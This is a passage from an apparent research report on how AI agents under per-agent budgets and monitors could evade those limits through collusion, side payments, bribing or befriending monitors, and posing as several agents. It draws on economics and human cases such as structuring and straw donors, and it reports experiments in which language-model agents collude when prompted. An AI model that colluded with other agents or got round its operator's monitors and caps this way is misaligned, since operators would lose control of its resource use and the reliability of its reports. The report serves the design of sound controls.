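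That calculation changes if a hidden breach costs the company more than the worker gains from it. If each breach does 100 dollars of damage, paying nothing is cheaper only when fewer than 8% of monitors are corruptible. Limits meant to prevent serious harm fit this case more often than limits meant to save money.

Monitors can also be wrong. In *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, Che, Huang and Zhang (2021) model a supervisor who watches two agents and sometimes gets a false signal about their effort. They identify a trade-off between inaccurate supervision and collusion, since a supervisor who truthfully reports every signal also reports the false ones.

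### Colluders who keep secrets from each other

In Tirole's example, the worker knows what the monitor has found and how large a payment would keep the monitor silent. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, study colluders who hide information from each other as well as from the principal. Each colluder has a reason to misstate to the other what a deal is worth, just as each has a reason to mislead the principal.

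As a result, bribes that would benefit both sides can fail. Suppose silence is worth 10 to the worker, and the monitor's lowest acceptable bribe is either 4 or 9, with equal probability. The worker gains 1 for certain by offering 9. If it offers 4, it gains 6 half the time, or 3 on average, so it offers 4. Half the time the monitor refuses and reports the proof, although a bribe of 9.50 would have left both better off.

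This friction sometimes protects the principal completely. *Consulting collusive experts* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2020) reports that Laffont and Martimort showed that a principal with two producers, each with a high or low cost, can do as well as if the producers could not collude. The result applies to collusion over what the producers report after each has agreed to take part, and it assumes weak collusion, in which neither producer can threaten the other for refusing a deal.

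Friction gives less protection when the parties' circumstances are related. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, consider people who share a public good and tend to value it similarly. The principal can reach the efficient outcome by checking each person's report against the others' if the people don't collude, but even the best rules fall short of that outcome if they do. By analogy, an operator could catch an inflated request for tokens by comparing it with requests from agents on similar tasks, but this fails if the agents all agree to inflate their requests.

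### Delegating to one of the agents

The principal can also put one agent in charge, pay it for results and let it make its own deal with the other, instead of asking the agents to report on each other. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, work out when this is best. In their model, an architect draws a plan and a builder carries it out. The builder can tell from the plan how hard the architect worked, but nobody can observe the builder's effort. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. Both agents start with no money, and no wage can be below zero.

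Suppose hard work costs each agent 1, and the project's chance of success is as follows.

| | Builder works | Builder shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Architect works | 80% | 60% |
| Architect shirks | 40% | 20% |

If the agents work in isolation, each needs a success bonus large enough to make its effort worthwhile. The builder's effort raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so the builder needs a bonus of 1/0.2 = 5. The architect's effort raises it by 40 points, so the architect needs 2.5. The expected total payment is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.

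The principal could save money by asking the builder whether the architect worked. The architect would then need a bonus of only 1.25, enough to cover its cost at an 80% chance of success, and the expected bill would fall to 5. But the builder's pay does not depend on its answer, so an architect that shirked could pay the builder to keep quiet.

Suppose instead that the principal pays the builder 6.25 for a success and lets it hire the architect. The builder promises the architect 1.25 if the project succeeds and the plan is good. The builder keeps the other 5, which is just enough to make its own effort worthwhile. The principal's expected payment is again 5, and this arrangement doesn't rely on a report that could be falsified.

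With other numbers, delegation can cost more than honest reporting would have. But Baliga and Sjöström prove that when agents can collude and everyone can see all messages and wages, no scheme costs less than simple success bonuses divided correctly between the agents. This often means giving the whole bonus to one agent.

The builder is usually the better choice to put in charge because it can judge the architect's work. The architect may be the better choice if its work takes a lot of effort for what it adds and a good plan makes the builder's effort more productive. When in charge, the architect works hard because a good plan reduces the bonus the builder needs. The two might be jointly better off if the architect shirked, but the builder has no money to pay it to shirk. Agents without savings can't always reach the deal that is best for them jointly, which benefits the principal.

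Secrecy can also break collusion. If the principal pays random wages in private, and the wage is sometimes zero, an agent that promised a bribe can always claim that it received nothing, so its partner has little reason to believe the promise. Secret reports have a similar effect, because nobody can check whether an agent kept quiet as agreed. Baliga and Sjöström warn that courts might struggle to enforce random wages. They also warn that secret reports fail if the principal can collude too, since it would persuade each agent to send whatever report reduces the other's pay.

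The case for delegation also depends on when the agents start to collude. Mookherjee and colleagues study an expert who advises a principal about an agent's costs, where the expert and the agent know each other beforehand and decide together whether to take part. In that setting, letting the expert hire the agent is always worse for the principal than ignoring the expert and dealing with the agent directly. The expert adds its own margin to the agent's, and the principal cannot recover this margin in advance by charging the expert for the job. Consulting the expert is still typically worthwhile if the principal also keeps its own contract with the agent.

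Agents that a company starts itself do not normally choose whether to take part, so they are closer to Baliga and Sjöström's case. An outside firm's orchestrator that brings its own sub-agents is closer to Mookherjee and colleagues' case, and a company that hires such an orchestrator has more reason to set the sub-agents' terms itself.

### Hammond's theorem on hidden trade

All these schemes deal with false reports. Agents under separate limits can also trade what the rules have given them. Hammond (1987), in *Markets as Constraints*, covers both kinds of cheating. His theorem is about a continuum economy, an idealised economy with so many people that no individual affects the whole. It says that no finite coalition can gain by combining lies with hidden trade in exchangeable goods if

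1. everyone faces the same linear prices for those goods, and
2. people whom the designer cannot tell apart face identical budget sets.

A price is linear if twice the amount always costs twice as much. A person's budget set is everything they could choose to buy. Hammond proves that the same conditions are also necessary under further assumptions, which extend those of a classic theorem on when markets can support an efficient outcome.

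Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, gives a short proof that linear prices are sufficient. Let p be the prices and m_i the amount person i may spend. Suppose i lies to get a bundle x_i, then adds a hidden trade t_i and ends up better off than by telling the truth. The final bundle must cost more than m_i, or i would have bought it openly. But x_i alone was affordable, so

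p·(x_i + t_i) > m_i ≥ p·x_i, and therefore p·t_i > 0

Every member of the coalition would have to receive goods worth more than it gives up. That is impossible, because whatever one member receives, another gives up, so the trades add up to zero.

The converse needs three main assumptions. First, people can always become slightly better off through some small change in their tradable goods. Second, the sets of feasible bundles are convex or consist of convex pieces, which allows for goods that come only in whole units. Third, almost nobody can afford only the cheapest feasible bundle. Under these assumptions, if a system lacks common linear prices, some finite group can profit by combining lies and trades.

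### A cap is not a linear price

A per-agent limit on a tradable resource works like a price that stays low up to the limit and then becomes infinite. We can infer from the theorem that such a limit can leave agents with different shadow prices, and so with a reason to trade.

In the earlier token example, agents A and B were each capped at 100,000 tokens. Their shadow prices were 1 and 5 cents per thousand, and they could gain 80 cents by trading. Suppose the company instead removes the caps and sells tokens at 3 cents per thousand. Each agent buys until another thousand is worth 3 cents to it, so A buys 60,000 and B buys 140,000. Their total use is unchanged, and neither can offer the other a better price than the company does.

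Other non-linear prices also give agents a reason to make deals. With a bulk discount, one agent can buy for everyone. If the price rises with use, a heavy user can have others buy on its behalf. This explains why splitting a project among several agents lowered a squared impact penalty but not a linear one.

The requirement about budget sets also rules out the common practice of basing budgets on agents' descriptions of their work when the company can't check them. Suppose agents that describe their work as research get 200,000 tokens and agents that describe it as editing get 100,000. Every editor then has a reason to call its work research, because it can sell the tokens it doesn't need.

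Hammond's later paper allows non-linear prices for goods that people cannot trade. A company can therefore keep per-agent limits on things agents cannot transfer, such as the memory of one machine or a fixed deadline, without encouraging hidden trade.

The sufficiency proof assumes a continuum of agents, but it also holds for ten if the company fixes the price in advance and no agent can influence it. The harder problem is that setting a price does not guarantee how much the agents will use. If the company underestimates their demand, they could use far more than 200,000 tokens at 3 cents per thousand.

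### Rules that no bribe can manipulate

James Schummer showed in *Manipulation through Bribes* (2000) that few rules can respond to what agents say they need without leaving room for bribes. He considers rules that choose an outcome and payments based on the agents' reported values, and calls a rule bribe-proof if no agent can ever profit by paying another to misreport.

He first shows that, under a bribe-proof rule, a small change in one agent's report can cause only a small change in another's payoff. He then assumes that the possible valuations form a connected set, so that small steps lead from any valuation to any other. If there are finitely many outcomes, or the valuations are connected smoothly enough, no agent's payoff can depend on the others' reports. If the range of possible valuations is also rich enough, the rule must be constant, meaning it picks the same outcome and payments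 whatever anyone reports.

The logic resembles that of the second-price auction. When an agent does best by reporting truthfully, a very small lie lowers its payoff very little. If that lie noticeably helps another agent, the second agent can pay the first to tell it. A rule can prevent such deals only by making an agent's payoff independent of what others report.

Giving every agent 100,000 tokens, whatever it asks for, is a constant rule. No agent gains by paying another to misstate its needs, because reports don't affect the allocation. But in Schummer's model, agents can only bribe each other over reports, not trade what they receive. Identical caps therefore pass his test but fail Hammond's, because they leave agents with different shadow prices. A price fixed in advance passes both tests in the token example. This rule is not constant, since agents with greater needs buy more, but no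 agent's payoff depends on another's report. Schummer's last result does not apply to it, because agents that care only about their own tokens have too narrow a range of preferences to meet his richness condition.

### When the principal gains from letting agents trade

Trade between agents can also benefit the principal. In *Regulating trade among agents*, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) find that whether a principal should allow it depends on what the agents know about each other. If they see only what the principal sees, the principal cannot gain from their side contracts, because it could have written the same terms into the official contract. If they can observe each other's effort, they can reward effort and punish shirking that the principal can't see.

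In a simple version of this problem, two agents dislike risk, and chance affects each one's output. The principal pays a share α of output to encourage effort, and must compensate the agents for the risk this brings. Let r measure their dislike of risk, σ² the variance of the luck in each output, and ρ the correlation between the two agents' luck. Without side contracts, the principal does best to judge each agent partly against the other, which filters out shared luck. The total cost of risk is then

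r · α² · σ² · (1 − ρ²)

If the agents can see and contract on each other's effort, they act as a team and insure each other. Comparing them no longer works, because they would simply pool the results, but sharing the risk makes it cheaper to bear. The cost becomes

½ · r · α² · σ² · (1 + ρ)

| Correlation of luck, ρ | Cost without side contracts | Cost with side contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
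| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The costs in the table are multiples of r·α²·σ². Side contracts help the principal when the correlation is below one half and hurt it when the correlation is higher. Baliga and Sjöström found a similar result, without assuming risk aversion, in an example with an architect and a builder. Letting the builder watch and pay the architect cut the cost from 6 to 5, even though the two could collude.

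Side trades can also destroy a principal's source of information. *Information extraction and norms of mutual protection* (Bisin and Guaitoli, 2012) describes two teammates who can see each other's effort, which the principal cannot see. The principal offers each agent a fixed wage and asks it to report on the other. An agent reported for shirking loses part of its wage. The informant receives a payment that varies with output, so on average it gains from a true accusation and loses from a false one. Without side trades, both agents work hard, neither has anything to report, and the principal reaches the best possible outcome.

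Suppose someone offers the agents an additional contract that penalises an agent for reporting a partner who shirked and compensates an agent who is reported. The full wage is worth 10 to each agent, working hard costs it 3, and shirking costs it 1. Under the principal's contract alone, each agent works hard and ends up with 7. With the additional contract, both shirk and vouch for each other, so the principal pays full wages for poor work and each agent ends up with 9.

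Bisin and Guaitoli prove that each agent does better by accepting the additional contract whatever the other decides, so nobody has to organise a conspiracy. The contract can also be informal, like the unwritten rules that discourage police officers or schoolchildren from informing on one another, though they support these examples with anecdotes rather than systematic evidence. In their model, the same conditions that let the principal extract information also let a side contract prevent it, so they suspect that many other reporting schemes are vulnerable. They do not work out every outcome that side trades could produce. The problem also affects schemes that pay agents to reveal hidden contracts, such as one by the economist Yaron Leitner that a later section covers.

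In both lines of work, agents see each other's effort, so whether trade helps depends on what they are paid for. Agents paid for joint results gain by keeping each other working, while agents whose fixed wage depends on what they say about each other gain by keeping quiet. An operator that expects side trades should therefore rely more on results it can measure itself than on agents' reports about their partners. This is an inference from the two models, and it is of limited use for safety, where harm may be hard to measure until it is too late.

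### How well AI agents fit the assumptions

In Tirole's model, the principal knows what silence is worth to the worker and what a bribe is worth to the monitor, but an operator of AI agents may know neither. A monitor that acts only to raise its score for catching breaches might have no use for tokens or money. A bribe would then be worth very little to it, and a small reward would be enough to keep it honest.

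But the monitor may help the worker without being paid. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, language-model agents granted most of the favours that others asked of them. Suppose bribes are impossible, but the monitor values each dollar the worker gains at 30 cents. It will hide the proof unless it earns at least $3 for reporting. Mookherjee and colleagues prove that an expert's altruism towards the agent leaves the principal worse off, and conclude that principals should consult experts with no personal connection to the agent. For AI agents, that might mean using a monitor from another developer, or one that never exchanges messages with the workers.

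Linear prices can also fail when an agent has finished and wants nothing more. Hammond's proof rules out coalitions in which every member gains, but a finished agent can help another without gaining or losing anything. If the company gives each agent a non-refundable allowance to spend on tokens at 3 cents per thousand, a finished agent can spend the rest of its allowance on tokens for another agent. The company would have to let agents keep or return unspent money for some purpose they value, so that giving tokens away has a cost.

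How much value AI agents lose in a side contract depends on what they transfer. In the earlier example, agent B spent 3,000 tokens requesting and reading a search worth 20,000, so it kept 85% of the value, close to the 80% in Tirole's example. Copying a file or a password loses almost nothing. An operator that makes transfers more wasteful can offer its monitors smaller rewards for honest reports. If only half of a bribe's value reached the monitor, the reward could fall from 8 to 5.

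AI agents may also have fewer secrets from each other than Laffont and Martimort's colluders. Two copies of one model that read the same files can probably guess each other's lowest acceptable bribe, so fewer side deals would fail. Enforcing the deals is a separate obstacle, since researchers enforced the payment contracts that language models kept to in experiments.

All these results also assume that the principal knows how many parties there are. A linear price still works if one agent poses as ten, because 100,000 tokens cost the same under one name or ten, but the agent can collect a free allowance ten times. Tirole's reward fails if the worker and the monitor are one agent under two names, because no value is lost in passing a bribe between them and the company has to pay the full 10 for an honest report.

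## How people and firms have got round limits set per person or per firm

The authority in mechanism design foresees how people might work together to get round its rules, whereas real authorities have usually found out afterwards how people did it and then changed the rules. Their experience is evidence about people and firms, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without changing the activity much. The term usually refers to legal manoeuvres. Splitting a cash transaction to avoid a report, or donating to a politician in a friend's name, relies on the same idea but is a crime in the United States.

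### Reciprocal deposits

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays the bank's depositors up to a limit. According to the FDIC's *Your Insured Deposits* (2024), the limit is $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of ownership, such as single or joint accounts. The agency adds together all the single accounts that one person owns at one bank, including those at different branches. In its example, Marci Jones has three accounts in her own name and a fourth in the name of her one-person business. They hold $260,000 between them, so $10,000 is uninsured. She could insure that $10,000 by moving it to another bank, because the FDIC insures deposits at each bank separately.

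A customer with $1 million could therefore insure all of it by opening accounts at four banks, but a deposit network can spread the money for them. Lu and Scida (2026) describe how this works in *Reciprocal Deposit Networks and Funding Stability*. The customer's own bank keeps $250,000 and sends $250,000 through the network to each of three other banks. Those banks send back deposits of the same size, so the first bank has as much money as before. The FDIC then insures the full $1 million instead of only $250,000. The customer deals with one bank and earns one interest rate, and the banks pay one another to settle any differences between their rates.

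No bank holds more than $250,000 of this customer's money, so the arrangement respects the limit at every bank. If the customer has D dollars and the network spreads them over n banks, the insured amount is

the smaller of D and 250,000 · n

As with token budgets, a customer's total insurance is limited only by the sum of the caps at each bank. *The Rise of Reciprocal Deposits* (2025), an article from the network operator R&T, reports 2,105 participating banks in September 2025. A customer who could use all of them would in principle have $526 million of insurance.

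The law permits this because Congress set the limit for each bank separately and has never told the FDIC to add up a depositor's money across banks. It has restricted the banks instead. Regulators look closely at brokered deposits, which a bank gets through a middleman, and banks that hold them pay more for insurance. A 2018 law let sound banks exempt their reciprocal deposits from this treatment, up to the lesser of $5 billion or 20% of their liabilities.

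Congress raised that ceiling in July 2026. Under the U.S. Code's *Brokered deposits* section, as amended, a qualifying bank can exempt an amount equal to 50% of its first $1 billion of liabilities, 40% of the next $9 billion, and 30% of those between $10 billion and about $96.3 billion. The FDIC's *Interim Final Rule on Reciprocal Deposits* (2026) puts the resulting maximum at $30 billion.

| Bank's total liabilities | Exempt under the 2018 law | Exempt since July 2026 |
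|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $25 billion | $5 billion | $8.6 billion |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion |

A bank can hold more than this, but the excess counts as brokered deposits. The House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026) lists the change under the heading "Keeping Deposits Local", in a part of the law about community banks. Small banks want these networks because without them they can lose their largest customers to bigger banks.

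Reciprocal deposits grew from about $156 billion in December 2022 to $440 billion in September 2025, by R&T's count. Much of the growth followed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Lu and Scida used records of payments between banks to compare 1,251 banks that already held reciprocal deposits with 765 similar banks that did not. The banks with reciprocal deposits had larger net inflows during the crisis. By the end of 2025, about 47% of American banks were taking part.

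Edward Prescott and Grant Rosenberger, whose study the Cleveland Fed (2024) summarises, expect demand for reciprocal deposits to jump again the next time depositors worry about bank failures. They write that these deposits would then "have, in effect, raised the deposit insurance limit". The networks help small banks keep their customers in a panic, but they also remove large depositors' reason to avoid reckless banks, so whether raising the limit this way is a fault depends on what Congress wants the limit to do. Lu and Scida mention the second effect as a risk but do not weigh it against the benefits.

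### Structuring

Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. In July, Roland (2026) wrote in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs* that members of Congress wanted to raise the threshold and that Treasury officials might take steps to do so.

Suppose a criminal has $45,000 in cash and pays five helpers $100 each to deposit $9,000 apiece. Each deposit is below the reporting threshold, so a bank that looked at each one separately would report nothing. The $100 fee is a side payment that buys a form of slack, the helper's unused room under the threshold.

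The first answer was to add the deposits up. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* rule, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. If the five helpers visit five branches of one bank on the same business day, and the bank knows whom they work for, it has to report the combined $45,000.

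This rule has gaps. The bank may not know that the helpers are connected. The helpers can also go to five different banks, or to one bank on five different days, so no bank has more than $9,000 to add up on any day.

Congress dealt with these gaps by making the splitting a crime, called structuring. The definition, reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*, covers cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days" if the purpose is to evade the reports, so no bank's total has to reach $10,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Structured transactions* rule also forbids helping someone else to structure, so the five helpers break the law too.

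Under this approach, whether deposits are legal depends on their purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop earns has done nothing wrong, but someone who deposits the same sums to avoid a report has committed a crime, even if the money was earned legally. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant also knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report.

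People who leave little evidence of a plan can still evade the rules, and investigators still have a large volume of reports to search. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers that Orrick (2026) summarises. The letter also cites a 2024 government audit, which found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports. An unused report may still matter years later, but a threshold that produces so many reports makes it harder to notice the few that belong together.

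### Position limits in futures markets

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. A trader who holds enough contracts for one delivery month can push the price up, because sellers who cannot find the goods elsewhere have to settle on that trader's terms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of these markets, therefore limits how many contracts a speculator can hold. The limits it adopted in 2020 cap corn holdings in the delivery month at 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels.

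A trader who wants 3,000 contracts might ask two friends to hold 900 each, promising to cover their losses in return for most of their profits. All three could then be within a per-person limit. The danger to the market would be the same as if the trader held all 3,000, because one person would decide when to sell.

The Commodity Exchange Act deals with this in its definition of the limit, which adds a trader's positions to those of anyone the trader controls. It also treats people who act under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding" as a single person. The CFTC's rules add an ownership test, so a person generally has to count every account in which they control the trading or own at least 10%.

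Counting together all accounts with a shared owner would sometimes go too far. For example, a pension fund may own 15% of each of two trading firms that have had no contact with each other. The CFTC therefore exempts a partly owned firm if it makes its own trading decisions, does not share them with the owner, and has written procedures that keep the two separate. The exemption shows that shared ownership matters to the regulator mainly as a sign of shared decisions.

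The CFTC used the clause on agreements in a case against the Hunt family of Texas. In 1977, several family members together held more than 20 million bushels of soybean futures, when the limit was 3 million per person. Some of the contracts were in the accounts of Nelson Bunker Hunt's children. The family said its members traded independently, but a court found that they had acted together, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in 1979.

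A family that trades the same crop at the same time leaves plenty of evidence of an implied agreement, which is much harder to prove between strangers who settle up privately. Yaron Leitner's model of position limits, covered in the section on hidden exchanges, starts from that difficulty. The rule doesn't cover traders who reach the same view of the market separately, even if their combined holdings are as large as the Hunts' were.

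### Straw donors

American law also limits gifts to political candidates. For the 2025 and 2026 elections, one person can give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, and the primary and general election count separately.

A donor who wants to give a candidate $35,000 for one election can ask ten employees to give $3,500 each and then pay them back. Lawyers call the employees straw donors, and the repayment is a side payment. In the notation of the first section, each employee's x_i is 3,500, which is exactly the cap b_i, but the candidate owes one person a favour for the full $35,000.

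Congress forbids making a campaign contribution in another person's name, knowingly letting someone else use one's name, and knowingly accepting such a contribution. All three parties therefore risk punishment, and any of them can expose the others. The minimum fine for a deliberate violation above $10,000 is three times the amount involved. Campaigns also have to publish the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 over an election cycle. If ten junior employees of one company each give the maximum on the same day, a journalist can find them in the public records.

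The writer Dinesh D'Souza pleaded guilty in 2014 to using straw donors. One person could give a Senate candidate at most $5,000 for the primary and general elections together, but D'Souza repaid other people for $20,000 in gifts to one candidate. He received a presidential pardon in 2018.

Prosecutors can win such cases because a repayment usually leaves a trace in a bank account. The cases are harder to win if the employer waits six months and adds the money to a bonus. A well-connected supporter can legally persuade a hundred friends to donate, as long as they give their own money and aren't repaid. Since 2010, donors have also been able to give unlimited sums to groups that campaign for a candidate without coordinating with the candidate's staff, so wealthy donors have less need of straw donors.

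### Capital rules and securitisation

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the basic international standard was 8% of a bank's assets, adjusted for risk. A bank that made $1 billion of ordinary business loans needed $80 million of capital.

A bank could reduce that figure by setting up a conduit, a separate company that bought the bank's loans. The conduit raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that investors had to renew every few weeks or months. Investors would not have lent so cheaply without the bank's backing, so the bank guaranteed to repay them if they stopped renewing. The loans were no longer on the bank's balance sheet, but the bank would still lose money if borrowers defaulted.

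The saving came from how the rules treated the guarantee. Before 2005, American regulators counted none of a short-term guarantee of this kind when working out how much capital a bank needed. From 2005 they counted 10% of it, so the bank needed $8 million of capital instead of $80 million. In the terms used for AI agents, the bank had its use of a limited resource counted elsewhere, but it still bore the risk that the limit was meant to control.

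Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied these conduits before and during the crisis. They found that commercial banks had used them to securitise $1.3 trillion of assets, with explicit guarantees. Securitising means turning loans into debt that investors can buy, and it is usually justified as a way to spread risk. But the banks structured the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, and banks with less capital did so more. We would expect this if capital rules were an important motive, because a bank that is short of capital gains most from needing less of it.

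In a 2010 version of the paper, Acharya and colleagues report that banks bore most of the losses in the crisis, and few reached outside investors. Banks with more exposure to conduits had lower share returns when the crisis began. Over the following year, conduits had to pay more to borrow and could sell less commercial paper, especially if their guarantees were weak or the banks behind them were risky. Acharya and colleagues conclude that banks had used this kind of securitisation to concentrate risk while holding less capital against it.

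These findings describe banks as a group and do not prove each bank's motive. Conduits also gave banks cheap short-term funding, which some might have wanted anyway. Still, the link with low capital and the form of the guarantees are hard to explain without the rules.

Accountants and regulators responded by treating some of these separate companies as part of the bank. Since 2010, American accounting rules have required a bank to put a conduit on its own balance sheet if the bank directs the conduit's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. American regulators then ended the exemption that had kept such assets out of the capital calculation. Basel III, a later set of international rules, added a cruder limit on a bank's total exposure relative to its capital. This limit covers many of the bank's guarantees and makes little adjustment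 for risk.

A bank can still lend to an investment fund that makes loans, instead of making those loans itself. If the fund's investors take the first losses, the bank usually needs less capital than it would for making the same loans directly. In this case some of the risk really has moved to the investors. The regulator has to judge whether enough has moved to justify the lower requirement, which takes more information than checking whose name is on the loans.

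### A threshold on the total from the start

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The count is cumulative by design. It includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, if these are meant to make the model more capable before its release.

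Suppose two companies train one model in turn, and each uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Neither would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ per company, but under the Act the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. However the companies divide the work and pay each other, the total stays the same, and nobody has to prove an agreement between them or ask about their purpose. In the notation for token budgets, the Act's threshold applies to y_k, the effort behind project k, while a per-agent limit applies to x_i.

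Developers can still get round the count, because it applies to one model at a time. If a developer trains five models with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each and runs them together, each is below the threshold, although their combined training took 2 × 10²⁵. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it, but that would help only if one of the five were that capable alone. A cumulative count also depends on honest records. The second company to train a model may not know how much computing the first one used, and a developer that trains on another model's answers benefits from computing it never did.

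The Act's threshold is harder to get round by trading than the other rules because it applies to a single object, however many people contribute to it. The limits on deposit insurance and political gifts apply to each person, so someone who reaches one can get round it by bringing in other people.

### Adding up accounts

Authorities have been most successful when they could show that one person controlled several accounts, or that several people had agreed to act together. Control is usually documented, for example in a power of attorney, a share register or a guarantee. Agreements are documented less often, but courts can infer them from repayments, family ties and trades that move together. Without common control or an agreement, as when traders happen to hold the same opinion, the law normally treats the accounts as separate, however large their combined effect.

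When an authority starts adding up transactions, the activity tends to move to where they aren't added up. People take cash to another bank or wait until the next day, loans move to funds, and political money goes to groups with no cap. A ban on splitting transactions to evade a rule still applies when the activity moves, but someone has to prove the purpose. The rules on cash therefore add up transactions automatically to catch the easy cases, and make deliberate splitting a crime to cover the rest.

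Reciprocal deposits are the exception. The networks record every placement, so it would be easy to add up each depositor's total, but Congress has chosen to let these deposits grow. An operator who finds agents pooling their quotas can likewise either close the gap or accept that the real limit is higher than the written one.

### Where the comparison with AI agents is weak

A company that runs ten agents controls all ten, so they would count as one trader under the CFTC's test. The company can therefore group them under one cap without first proving an agreement among them, an option that a later section takes up. It can also read the agents' messages and stop them on suspicion, while a prosecutor needs evidence that will convince a court. In these respects, the company is much better placed than the FDIC or the CFTC.

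In other respects, limits on AI agents are harder to enforce. Fines and prison deter people from structuring and from using straw donors, but they may not deter an agent. Both offences also depend on intent. An agent may split a job into small pieces because they are easier to handle, and its written reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it meant to get round a limit.

Legal tests of control and agreement also assume that different people make decisions independently. Ten copies of one model, given similar instructions, may all decide to help the same project without exchanging messages or payments. They would look like traders who share an opinion, whose accounts the law does not combine, but their behaviour would have a common cause that human traders rarely have. A shared model might be a better reason to combine the copies' accounts than a proven agreement.

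The known cases of people getting round such limits cover only those who were caught or had no need to hide. Nobody knows how many straw donors were never found, so an operator cannot use the successful prosecutions to estimate what share of side payments a similar rule would stop.

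## What AI agents have done in experiments and in the July 2026 incident

Few studies directly test whether AI agents can use side payments to get around per-agent limits. A direct test would give several agents separate, enforced budgets and tasks of unequal size, then compare their behavior with and without a way to pay one another. None of the work in this section does that, but it is relevant to three conditions that must all hold: agents must be willing to collude, they must be willing to trade, and the trade must get around an actual limit.

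### Measuring what a coalition costs its team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, test whether language models collude inside a team that is meant to cooperate. They treat teamwork as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the team's score is a sum of smaller scores that each depend on only a few of those choices:

F(x) = Σ_k f_k(x_{S_k})

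Here x is the list of all the agents' choices, and S_k picks out the choices that affect the k-th smaller score. The agents discuss their skills, costs and preferences for several rounds, and then each makes its choice.

In one of the three settings, agents act as software engineers dividing up small jobs, such as writing a test or reviewing a change. Each agent claims at most one job. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs claimed, and falls with the effort they take and with any job claimed by two agents. The other settings are a group of hospitals, where departments schedule patients and one agent hands out supplies, and a workplace where agents schedule meetings.

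Casting teamwork this way makes it cheap to calculate what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently. Regret is the gap between that result and the actual one. The team's overall regret is

Δ = F(x*) − F(x)

where x* is the best set of choices. If nobody can work out the best set, x* can be what the same team does without collusion.

Overall regret can miss a coalition that takes the best jobs for itself while the total stays the same. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate a regret for each agent. If r_i is agent i's share of the score, then

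δ_i = (the largest r_i that agent i could have had, given the others' choices) − r_i(x)

The coalition's advantage is the average regret (δ) of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If two colluders in a team of six have regrets of 1 and 3, and the other four average 5, the advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. The advantage can also be positive by luck, so the relevant comparison is with the same team without a coalition. Another language model also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

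### Collusion in words and in actions

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel. In one version, the instructions did not suggest using it against anyone. In another, the instructions told the pair to maximise their combined reward. The table shows how many of the nineteen models had higher results than in a team with no private channel.

| | Coalition advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
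|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 | 2 |
| Private channel and instructions to favour the pair | 15 | 15 |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence, because about half of the 19 would show some rise by chance even if the channel had no effect. Across all the models, the private channel alone raised the advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The collusion rating rose reliably, by an average of 0.51, but the change is small. On one version of the rating scale, a score of 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In one of the private messages, an agent claims a job and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work, which most operators would welcome.

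Results also differed between models. GPT-4.1-mini had a high advantage in the first runs, so the researchers tested it on 50 random versions of the problem instead of ten. Its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its high first result. Larger models tended to gain less than smaller ones from an unprompted private channel. In a comparison of six models across all three settings, Claude Opus 4.6's advantage was consistently low, even when it was instructed to favour the pair.

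Some agents agreed to collude and then did not, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In one such case, involving a pair of agents running Kimi-K2-Instruct, the researchers let the colluders choose jobs first, in case other agents had been claiming the ones they wanted. This made little difference. The two agents did not take the available jobs that were better for the pair. More forceful instructions did not necessarily help colluders. In tests with the same model, a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward produced a larger advantage than instructions that urged deception and manipulation.

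These results are evidence that agents will collude, mainly when prompted to, but they do not show agents getting around a limit. The engineers' available hours come closest to a per-agent limit. An agent that takes a job longer than its available hours lowers the team's score, but no agent can lend its hours to another.

### Favours and control over supplies

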